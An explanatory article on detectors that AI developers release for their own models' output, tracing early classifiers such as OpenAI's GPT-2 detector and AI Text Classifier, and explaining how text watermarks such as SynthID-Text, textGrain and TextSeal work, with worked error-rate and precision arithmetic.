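# Do AI developers' detectors for their own models reduce misuse?

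## What is a developer-released detector, and how could it reduce misuse?

On 7 July 2026, an X account posted a picture that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran the picture through a public OpenAI tool and found a hidden mark left by OpenAI's image generator (Payne, *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, 2026).

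A developer-released detector is a tool from the developer of a generator (an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video) that estimates whether a file or text came from that generator. This is a narrower question than whether any AI made the item. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes one such tool from OpenAI, which was limited at launch to OpenAI's own content. If the tool finds no signal, it gives no verdict, because somebody may have removed the signal.

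Most detectors of this type cover only content from the developer's own products. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) surveyed five that were available in summer 2026, from Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that this was true of all but Nvidia's. Google has since opened a detection site to everyone, on 7 October, that also covers content from its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026).

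### Four ways to recognise generated content

A trained classifier is a model that has learned statistical differences between generated and human-made content from many examples of each. It can work on files to which no mark has been added. Krishna, Song and colleagues report in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) that OpenAI made a text classifier, which it put online in 2023, by training one of its GPT models on the output of 34 language models and on human writing from Wikipedia and other sources. Nvidia's video detector also checks each frame for statistical traces, whichever model made the video. These traces are unintended. Rewriting can remove them, and a new model may not leave them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show that they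 comply with the EU's AI Act, makes this kind of detection optional. Its drafters judged the technique too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to content while producing it, and a watermark detector tests for that pattern. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A secret key and the preceding words determine which word the model picks, and anyone with the key can later test whether a passage's word choices match it. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely used family of watermarks. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026, and Anthropic's text watermark is a version of it.

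Content Credentials are signed information attached to a file about how the file was created. They follow an open standard called C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), and any compatible software can read them. They can hold more detail than a watermark, including who signed the information and what edits followed, but they are easier to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting a file, or changing its format, can strip or break them. Plain text cannot carry them. The Commission therefore asks signatories of its code to put both credentials and a watermark into most images, audio and video, and accepts a watermark alone for plain text.

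A developer can also store its model's outputs and check suspect items against them. Krishna and colleagues built such a system for text. It finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text, in either meaning or shared words, and flags the text if the similarity passes a threshold. They stored 15 million outputs, had a second model paraphrase some of them, and set the threshold so that the system flagged 1% of human-written texts. The system detected 97% of the paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia.

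Matching's detection rate fell from 90% to 80% as the store of Wikipedia-based text grew from 1 million outputs to 15 million, because a larger store holds more texts that a human passage might happen to resemble. The method also did poorly on short passages, finding fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when given only 20 tokens (about 15 English words). Krishna and colleagues also warn that a public search of this type is a privacy risk, since it reveals something about what other people have generated.

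OpenAI has kept its Sora detection tools in-house. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio searches that could trace a video to Sora, a video product the company closed in April 2026. It describes their accuracy only as "high".

The developer's advantage over an outside detection company depends on the method. It is very large for watermarks, because an outsider cannot test for the pattern without the key. Anthropic notes that detection firms such as Pangram have to rely on habits of phrasing instead, like overuse of the word "quietly". Matching gives the developer a similar advantage. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that only the model's owner can keep a full record of its outputs. With Content Credentials, the developer needs a private key to sign a file, but anyone can check the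 signature. The advantage is probably smallest for classifiers. The developer has the model and can produce training examples before release, but an outside firm can buy access afterwards and do much the same.

Most of these advantages disappear with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The user can switch off any watermark, and the developer never sees the outputs.

### Error rates and precision

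The true positive rate (TPR) of a detector is the share of generated items that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items not made by the generator that the detector flags. Apparent false positives do occur. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not.

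The two rates are linked because detectors generally compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more generated items, but also more items that were not generated. A true positive rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Krishna and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1% for every detector they tested, and remarked that even 1% is probably too high for real use.

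A person looking at a positive result needs a further number, the precision, which is the share of flagged items that really were generated:

Precision = (TPR × share generated) / (TPR × share generated + FPR × share not generated)

The "share generated" is the share among the items that people submit to the detector, and it can matter more than the detector's quality. On Wikipedia-based text, the matching system had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. If it receives 10,000 such texts and half came from the generator, it flags 4,000 generated texts and 50 others, for a precision of almost 99%. If only one in a hundred came from the generator, it flags 80 generated texts and 99 others, and the precision falls to 45%. A fact-checker who submits a few suspicious pictures is closer to the first situation. A platform that scans every upload may well be in the second, and would need a false positive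 rate far below 1%.

Even a correct positive result does not show that the model came up with the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a text can carry the mark when Claude has only translated or summarised what a person wrote.

### The misuse in view

Developers and regulators worry about roughly four kinds of harm: political deception, fraud, passing off generated work as one's own, and sexual images of real people. Knowing where an item came from helps more with some of these than with others.

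A detector helps most directly with political deception, where the harm depends on people taking a fake for a record of something that happened. The McConnell picture is one example. Indicator's article on an AI photo editor on Google's phones gives hypothetical ones, such as a stack of ballot boxes added to a photo of a ditch, or an explosion near a polling place. Fraud depends on the same kind of false belief, but it usually happens in private. In another of Indicator's examples, a swindler fakes a picture of damage to a parked car and asks its owner for money. No fact-checker would see that exchange, so the owner would have to think of checking the picture before paying.

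When someone passes off AI output as their own work, such as the homework answers that Krishna and colleagues mention, the reader is often a teacher who has a reason to check and knows who submitted it. Sexual images are the hardest case for a detector, because they can humiliate the person in them even if every viewer knows they are fake. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, as Axios noted in *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). A detector might help a platform find such an image or help an investigator learn which product made it.

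### From detection to averted harm

Once someone has published an item, a detector can prevent harm only if five conditions are met. The item must come from a model that the detector covers, and the signal must survive any later cropping, compression or rewriting. Someone must then check the item, and someone, often a different person, must act on the result by removing the item, labeling it, publishing a correction or refusing to pay. Finally, that action must come in time to prevent the harm and must reach the people whom the item would have misled or hurt.

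The McConnell picture got through at least four of the five. It came from an OpenAI product, and its watermark survived as users took screenshots and shared them on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Snopes, another fact-checking site, also found the watermark, and both sites published their findings. Neither Payne nor The Next Web reports whether people who had believed the picture changed their minds.

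An item has to pass every step, so the shares multiply. Each share in this table counts only items that passed the previous step, and the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Left of 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| The item comes from a covered model | 0.4 | 400 |
| The signal survives | 0.7 | 280 |
| Someone checks | 0.1 | 28 |
| Someone acts on the result | 0.5 | 14 |
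| Acting prevents the harm | 0.5 | 7 |

Multiplying these factors gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.007, so the detector averts only 0.7% of the harm, even though the signal survives in most cases and half of all positive results lead to action.

On the same numbers, a watermark that survived every edit would raise the result from 0.7% to only 1%, whereas checking every item would raise it to 7%. People will not check everything by hand, so a gain that large would have to come from platforms that scan automatically. The Commission's code encourages developers to work towards detection inside the platforms. But when platforms scan everything, generated items make up the smallest share of what is checked, and precision is hardest to maintain.

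The calculation crudely treats all items alike, whereas fact-checkers pick items that are already spreading. Checking one viral picture may address more harm than checking a thousand pictures that hardly anyone saw, so the share of harm that gets past the third step could be well above the share of items. But an item that is already spreading has done some of its damage by the time anyone checks it.

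The chain also leaves out the opposite deception, in which people dismiss a real picture as fake. Days after the hoax, social media users claimed that a photo of McConnell released on 12 July was AI-generated or left over from 2023. Forensic experts cited in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023* (McCullough, 2026) found no evidence of AI generation. A developer's detector could not have shown that the photo was real, because it would find no signal in either a real photo or a fake from an unmarked generator.

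### Deterrence and displacement

A detector may also deter some would-be misusers from publishing in the first place, because they expect to be found out. This deterrence could have a larger effect than the chain, since it doesn't require anyone to check the particular item. But the person has to know that the detector exists, believe that someone will use it, and have something to lose.

That last condition is probably met much more often for some kinds of misuse than for others. Anthropic states that its watermark contains no information about the user, so a positive result indicates that its model wrote the text but not who used the model. A student who hands in an essay can be identified anyway, but someone who posts a fake picture from an anonymous account risks little beyond a correction.

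Other misusers may switch to a model that doesn't watermark its output, which is called displacement. The Next Web reports that images from open-source models and from companies outside the SynthID scheme carry no such watermark. Displacement weakens the chain at its first step. If half of the table's 400 items from covered models came from unmarked models instead, the share averted would fall from 0.7% to 0.35%, even with the same detector. If the unmarked model is worse or harder to run, switching may still hinder misusers, and a few may give up.

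A developer can't easily tell deterrence from displacement. If it counts misuse of its own generator, it will record the same drop whether people stopped making fakes or switched to other tools to make them.

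## Which detectors did developers first release, and what became of them?

The first detectors that developers released were trained classifiers, starting with ones for text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions at first, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this staged release and the accompanying detection work.

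In May 2019 OpenAI released a collection of GPT-2's outputs, along with a simple classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of words occur in a text. OpenAI tested it on an even mix of human and generated texts, so guessing would have scored 50%. Its accuracy was 88% on text from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), but only 74% on text from the largest and best, which has 1.5 billion. The scores rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 picked each word from its 40 most likely candidates, which makes the text less varied. Detection therefore depended partly on a setting that the person generating the text controls.

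### Grover and the case for self-detection

That same month, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued that the best defense against a generator is the generator itself. The paper's model, Grover, writes a news article to match details such as a headline, a date and the name of a news site. When it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters found the new versions slightly more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3).

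The team turned Grover into a detector by adding a final layer that labels an article as human or machine-written, then training it on 5,000 articles of each kind. The detector classified 92% of articles correctly, even when Grover's settings were the ones that made its articles hardest to detect. The best detectors built on other models were correct for 73%.

Much of that gap comes from the detectors' difference in size. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the others had at most 355 million. A Grover detector with 355 million parameters scored 79.5% on articles from the largest Grover, against 70% for a detector of the same size built on GPT-2 and 68% for one built on Google's BERT. Self-detection therefore added about nine percentage points at that size and about four at 124 million parameters.

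Zellers and colleagues trace the advantage to two side effects of how Grover writes. The first is that Grover learns only from human text, but when it writes an article, it has to build on its own earlier words. Small oddities add up, and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. A user can limit this drift by restricting the model to the most likely words, for example those that together account for 96% of the probability. The second side effect is that the resulting text contains no unlikely words, whereas human writers sometimes use a word from the excluded 4%. If each human word has a 96% chance of falling inside the limit, the chance that all *n* words of an article do so is 0.96ⁿ, which is about 1.7% for 100 words and practically zero for a full-length article. The absence of unlikely words is therefore a sign of generated text, and Grover is well suited to detecting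 it because the cut-off depends on Grover's own probabilities.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should share their generators. They simulated a defender trying to detect articles from the largest version of Grover, their news generator. With only a few examples from that version, the defender's accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. When the defender also had articles from a smaller Grover, 16 to 256 examples from the largest were enough to reach about 78%. Zellers and colleagues also argued that secrecy would offer little protection, because training the largest Grover cost about $25,000, which a determined propagandist could afford. They gave their models to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that sharing had benefits, but replied that releasing a model also enables misuse and that the defenses can fail.

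### OpenAI's GPT-2 output detector

When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, it added a stronger detector, built by training RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but isn't designed to write it. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. It also beat detectors of equal size built on GPT-2 itself, which partly contradicts the Grover result. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't have to generate text can use a more flexible design, such as reading in both directions. Both teams' results support the weaker claim that a detector needs plenty of output from the generator in question.

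The detector's accuracy also depended on how the text was generated. OpenAI trained versions of it on texts made with different model sizes and word-choice settings, then tested each version on all the others' texts. Some combinations scored about 50%. The version trained on the largest model's texts, with a varying limit on unlikely words, scored between 94% and 97% on every set. Accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached around 70 English words.

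OpenAI released the detector's code and weights publicly to help research on detection. It warned that 95% accuracy was too low for the detector to be used alone, and that people could study the detector to learn how to evade it. A few months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. When few texts are generated, a less accurate detector can flag more human texts than generated ones. Suppose one text in a hundred is generated, and a detector is wrong about 5% of human texts and 5% of generated ones. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 generated ones and 495 human ones, for a precision of 16%. With error rates of 0.1%, precision would be 91%.

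A detector that misses most generated texts can still be useful if it almost never flags a human one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and ran the Grover detector on the results. Solaiman and colleagues report that Grover caught only a small percentage of the generated texts but labeled nearly all the human ones correctly. If such a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have reason to suspect that the accounts are using a language model. This approach works only for those who can collect many texts from the same source, as a platform can.

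The GPT-2 detector has lasted longer than any later classifier. Microsoft still offers it in a model catalog, as *roberta-base-openai-detector*, for recognising GPT-2 text. But few people who want to deceive anyone today would use GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

### Early access for researchers, and a detector on paper

In 2021, Nvidia instead left it to outside specialists to build detectors for StyleGAN3, its generator of realistic images such as faces. Luebke explains in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* that, before releasing the generator's code, Nvidia gave test material to teams in a media forensics program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The teams received StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 unpublished photographs from the collection that had supplied the generator's training data.

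One team's detector reached up to 95% accuracy, although it was trained without any StyleGAN3 images. Another, from the Politecnico di Milano, had an "area under the curve" of 0.999, which means that it would score a random generated image higher than a random real one 99.9% of the time. Outsiders could evidently build good classifiers without Nvidia's model, but they needed Nvidia to give them a chance to test those classifiers before the public had the generator.

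In June 2023, Meta withheld Voicebox, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, but described a detector for it. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) had the model regenerate 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech in real recordings, and trained a classifier that correctly told the results from the originals in every case.

That perfect score is misleading, because the first classifier had most likely learned to recognise the vocoder, a separate program that turns Voicebox's output into audio. Voicebox itself produces a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Le and colleagues converted real recordings to spectrograms and back to audio with the vocoder, so that both sets carried its traces. Accuracy then fell to 91% for recordings that were 90% generated, and to 70% for those that were 30% generated.

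The published figures imply that even in the 90% case, the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the real speech that had passed through the vocoder. In the 30% case it flagged 27%. The low score for partly generated speech is a concern because a forger might well change only a few words. Le and colleagues attributed the low score to a crude method of averaging scores over the whole recording, in which the real parts outweigh the generated ones. They planned to investigate hidden fingerprints as an alternative. Five months later, Meta's *Audiobox* (2023) presented a successor that put a watermark in everything it generated.

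### OpenAI's AI Text Classifier

OpenAI released its second text detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It was a free web page where anyone could paste a text, and it reached a much wider public than the first. In *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study for the industry-backed nonprofit Partnership on AI, OpenAI wrote that teachers and others had been asking how to recognise AI text, and that other detectors were circulating without clear statements of their limits. OpenAI wanted to offer a tool, "though imperfect", that made such limits plain.

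To build the training data, OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, and had language models respond to the same prompts. Each human response therefore had AI counterparts on the same topic, so the classifier could not rely on topic to tell them apart. OpenAI then set a high threshold for flagging a text, to keep false positives rare.

The results were poor all the same. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the tool flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human ones. Suppose a university runs it on 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. It flags 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 human essays:

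Precision = 26 / (26 + 81) ≈ 24%

About three of every four flagged students would be innocent, and the detector would miss 74 AI-written essays. The university would learn almost nothing from a negative result, because 8.3% of the unflagged essays would be AI-written, compared with 10% of all essays.

On an even mix of human and AI texts, these rates give an accuracy of 58.5%, far below the GPT-2 detector's 95%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the newer test was meant to be hard. The task had also changed, because OpenAI had trained the GPT-2 detector to recognise that one model's output, while the 2023 tool had to recognise text from many companies' models, which by then wrote much better.

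OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and did much worse in languages other than English. It could also assign extremely high confidence to wrong answers when a text was unlike the classifier's training data. OpenAI advised against using the tool as the main basis for a decision, and said it was releasing the tool partly to learn whether imperfect detectors are useful.

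On 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its "low rate of accuracy". According to the case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI also withdrew it because the company worried that people would rely on it for consequential decisions despite the warnings. The Decoder asked why OpenAI had released the tool at all, since the company had known the error rates from the start.

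### ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier

ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, released its own classifier in 2023. It said the tool would help limit misinformation by making the source of a recording easier to check. Anyone could upload a file, and the classifier looked for characteristics that ElevenLabs' models leave in their audio. At launch, ElevenLabs reported accuracy of over 99% on unmodified files and over 90% on files that had been re-encoded or had echo added. It said that heavier editing reduced accuracy further and that adding other audio tracks also affected the result.

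ElevenLabs' later documentation, *AI speech classifier*, gives a precision of 99% and a recall (the true positive rate) of 80% on unmodified files, so the tool missed one generated file in five. If half of the test files were generated, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.8% and an overall accuracy of about 90%, well short of the 99% that the company had announced. The tool seems to have been cautious about flagging files, so a positive result was strong evidence that a recording was generated, but a negative result didn't rule that out.

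By August 2025, ElevenLabs warned on the page for its *AI Speech Classifier* that the tool did not reliably classify audio from the company's v3 model. The tool also checked only the first minute of a file. ElevenLabs now calls it a legacy tool that works only for older speech models. The company has put it inside a new Audio Detector, which looks for a watermark first and uses the classifier only when it finds none. The Audio Detector is free but requires an account.

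### The DALL·E 3 image classifier

OpenAI began work on recognising images made by its own models in early 2023 and considered three methods. According to the case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI ruled out attached information such as Content Credentials as a first step because a screenshot removes it. It thought a motivated person could evade watermarks fairly easily too. A classifier would still work on images that had been screenshotted or cropped, but OpenAI would have to decide who could use it.

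In October 2023 OpenAI announced a classifier for images made by DALL·E 3, the image generator it had just built into ChatGPT. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images. Accuracy stayed above 95% when OpenAI cropped, resized or compressed the images, or pasted text or pieces of real photos over small parts of them. OpenAI still held the classifier back. Browning (2023) reported in *OpenAI hesitates on releasing its AI image detector* that it did not yet meet the company's quality standards.

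OpenAI took from its text classifier the lesson that users may overlook a detector's limits and reach false conclusions, so it was cautious even about a tool with 99% accuracy. It also prioritized a tool that would withstand deliberate evasion, and accepted that this meant less openness. A main measure of the image classifier's success would be how much it helped OpenAI improve its own safety systems by showing how people used and spread its images, which doesn't require a public tool.

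In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to its classifier for detecting DALL·E 3 images. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that the classifier correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. Compression, cropping and changes in color saturation made little difference, but some other edits lowered the detection rate. The classifier was also less accurate at distinguishing DALL·E 3 images from those made by other AI models.

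There is no sign that OpenAI ever opened the classifier to the public. OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. A week later it launched a public verification tool that checks for SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials. When announcing the tool, OpenAI called the classifier an "initial research preview" from which it had learned.

### Why watermarks took over

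To make the published figures easier to compare, the table applies each detector to the same mix of items. It assumes that the GPT-2 detector's 5% error rate is the same for human and generated texts. For ElevenLabs, it uses the 0.8% false positive rate estimated above.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision if 1 item in 10 is generated | Precision if 1 in 100 is generated |
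|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 output detector (2019) | 95% | 5% | 68% | 16% |
| AI Text Classifier (2023) | 26% | 9% | 24% | 3% |
| AI Speech Classifier (2023) | 80% | 0.8% | 92% | 50% |
| DALL·E 3 classifier (2024) | 98% | 0.5% | 96% | 66% |

The speech and image classifiers seem accurate enough to help someone check a suspicious file. None of the four detectors would suit a platform that scans everything. If one in a hundred items were generated, a third of the items flagged by even the best detector would be false positives. These figures also come from the developers themselves, and all but the text classifier's were measured under favorable conditions. The image and speech tests used unmodified files, and the GPT-2 test used long passages from a model whose output the detector had trained on.

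Developers gave up even the image classifier, whose accuracy figures were excellent, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why they abandoned classifiers. A more basic problem is that classifiers depend on the generator's flaws, which developers are always working to remove. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if a model imitated human text perfectly, the text would contain nothing for a detector to find. Long before then, each new model may require retraining the classifier, as ElevenLabs' v3 did. A watermark avoids this problem because the developer adds it deliberately, however good the model becomes.

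In March 2024, OpenAI considered watermarks too easy to evade and preferred a classifier, but just over two years later it adopted the SynthID watermark.

Classifiers are still useful where there is no watermark. ElevenLabs keeps its old classifier because its watermark detector can't recognise audio its models produced before watermarking began. The need for classifiers is more lasting with open-weight models such as GPT-2, because the people who run them can leave a watermark out.

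## How do the watermark detectors that replaced them work?

A text watermark uses the random choices that a language model makes as it writes. Before each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the earlier sentence about cold weather, it might give "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%, if we ignore the other options. Software normally draws a random number to pick one. A watermark replaces or biases this draw with numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. The calculation uses a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key.

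To check a finished text, the detector repeats the calculation and tests whether the tokens fit the key better than expected by chance. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares this to coin flips that a computer generates from a secret number. The flips look random, but someone who knows the number can reproduce the sequence. The probability that twelve flips of a real coin would match the sequence is 2⁻¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

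### The green-list score

The simplest scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list for each new token. The software raises the probability of every green token before choosing the next token, so watermarked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary and *G* is the number of green tokens found, the score is:

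z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here *γT* is the expected number of green tokens in a text without the watermark, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the actual number varies by chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of the vocabulary is green at each position, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. Without the watermark, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. With a threshold of 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag this text, and 117 green tokens would have been enough. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would contain 130 or more.

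This arithmetic gives text watermarks a large advantage over classifiers. OpenAI had to estimate its text classifier's false positive rate from a sample of human writing, and the rate could differ for other kinds of writing. A watermark's rate follows from the formula because the key is unrelated to how people write. The developer can also choose a far lower rate. A threshold of 4.75 gives roughly one false positive per million texts. If a platform scans a million texts, 10,000 of them watermarked, and the detector finds only half of those, it would flag 5,000 watermarked texts and about one unwatermarked text.

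The formula assumes that the results at different positions are independent, and repetition breaks this assumption. If a person repeated a phrase twenty times, its green tokens would count twenty times. Detectors therefore score each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal2*.

Green lists distort what the model writes. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the watermark multiplies the weight of green tokens by nine. If only the likelier token is green, its probability rises to 99%. If only the other one is green, the two become equally likely. When each token has an even chance of being green, the likelier token's average probability falls from 90% to 82%. A smaller boost would distort the text less but make the watermark harder to detect.

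### Keeping the model's probabilities

The schemes developers use today avoid this distortion because, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised an early method of this type at OpenAI in 2022. He never published a paper about it, but he writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that it was the first proposal for watermarking language models that he knows of.

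In Aaronson's method, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *R* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4. If *R* is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the model writes "grey". With a different key or different preceding tokens it might write "overcast", and over all keys it does so exactly 60% of the time.

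The detector recalculates *R* for each token in a text, scores the token as −ln(1 − *R*), and adds up the scores. In unmarked text, *R* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because tokens with a high *R* were more likely to be chosen. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the total for unmarked text, so the developer can calculate the false positive rate too.

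With this method, the key determines every choice, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and the model can get stuck in a loop when the same few tokens recur. Newer schemes differ mainly in how they bring back variety. This weakens the signal, because a detector can test only the part of each choice that depends on the key.

### SynthID-Text and Claude's version of it

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps answers varied by choosing each token through a tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities using ordinary randomness, so the same token can appear more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. SynthID-Text then compares the candidates in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin flip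 settles ties. The winners go on to further rounds, with new 0s and 1s each time, until one token remains.

A single round with two candidates shows why the tournament preserves the model's probabilities. Take the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%:

- If the likelier token has a 1 and the other a 0, the likelier token loses only when both draws produce the other one. Its probability is 1 − 0.1² = 99%.
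- If the values are the other way round, the likelier token wins only when both draws produce it. Its probability is 0.9² = 81%.
- If both tokens have the same value, the probability stays at 90%.

The average is 90%, whereas the green list reduced it to 82%.

To check a text, the detector recalculates every token's 0s and 1s for all the rounds and averages them. The average is close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text. Google's experiments used 30 rounds. Drawing candidates for that many rounds would require over a billion per token, so the software instead calculates directly how each round shifts the probabilities.

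Google has released SynthID Text as open source. That doesn't enable outsiders to detect Gemini's watermark, because they still lack Google's key.

Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. Anthropic reports that it found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers in internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

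The watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, it may make too few changes for a detector to find the watermark.

Anthropic warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not watermark text reliably if the user changes the temperature or two other settings that control how freely the model picks among tokens. Detection of GPT-2 text also depended on similar settings.

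Anthropic describes the result of a check as a probability that Claude generated the text, but the statistical test measures how rarely an unmarked text would fit the watermark key as well as the checked text does. The probability that Claude generated the text also depends, as precision does, on what share of the checked texts come from Claude.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI announced its approach to text watermarking on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Its method, textGrain, limits how much of the model's randomness the key can remove.

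Entropy measures this randomness. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's paper on the method, gives a simplified example in Fan's interview *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). A model about to describe the weather gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%.

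An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example removes 12% of the randomness. With a 90–10 choice, it would remove 53%. In Aaronson's method, the key removes all of the randomness. With textGrain, OpenAI sets this share in advance.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) set out the procedure in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns. The software then decides how strongly to link each block to each column, and favors the links with high numbers. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the total probability that the model gave it. The links must also stay within the entropy budget:

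information that the column gives about the block ≤ β × entropy of the next token

The budget *β* ranges from 0, which means no watermark, to 1. After this calculation, the key determines which column is used. The model then uses ordinary randomness to pick a block according to the links in that column, and a token from that block. To check a text, the detector looks up the number for each token's block in the selected column. It converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, then adds up the scores with the same formula as Aaronson's method.

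Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, of the University of Pennsylvania, proved that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's method when people have replaced much of the text. For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the most likely token has a probability of about 90% at each position, their formulas imply that textGrain becomes undetectable when fewer than about 10% of the watermarked tokens remain, compared with about 3% for Aaronson's method. These percentages are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors and describe how the limits change as texts become very long.

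Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this weakness to the table's fixed number of columns, not to the budget itself. They built a toy watermark that removes as much entropy as textGrain but is detectable in some cases where textGrain isn't. Adding columns can help, but each token then takes more computation to generate.

TextGrain and SynthID-Text seem to detect unedited text about equally well. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). When Meta's researchers compared the two methods at settings that kept answers equally varied, each detected 89% of watermarked 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

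### TextSeal and Keyrings

Meta's TextSeal makes Aaronson's method less repetitive by switching at random between two keys. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it averages the scores for both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so a text has to be about twice as long to give the same confidence. TextSeal2, which followed in October 2026, blends the two keys into one and adds fresh randomness. In the comparison above, it detected 91% of answers, against 81% for the original TextSeal. Meta could also keep one of the keys secret and publish the other, so that anyone could run a weaker test.

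If another developer trains a model on text watermarked with TextSeal, the new model's output carries a detectable trace of the watermark. Meta presents this as a way to catch people who copy its models, but it also means that a positive result may come from text that no Meta model wrote.

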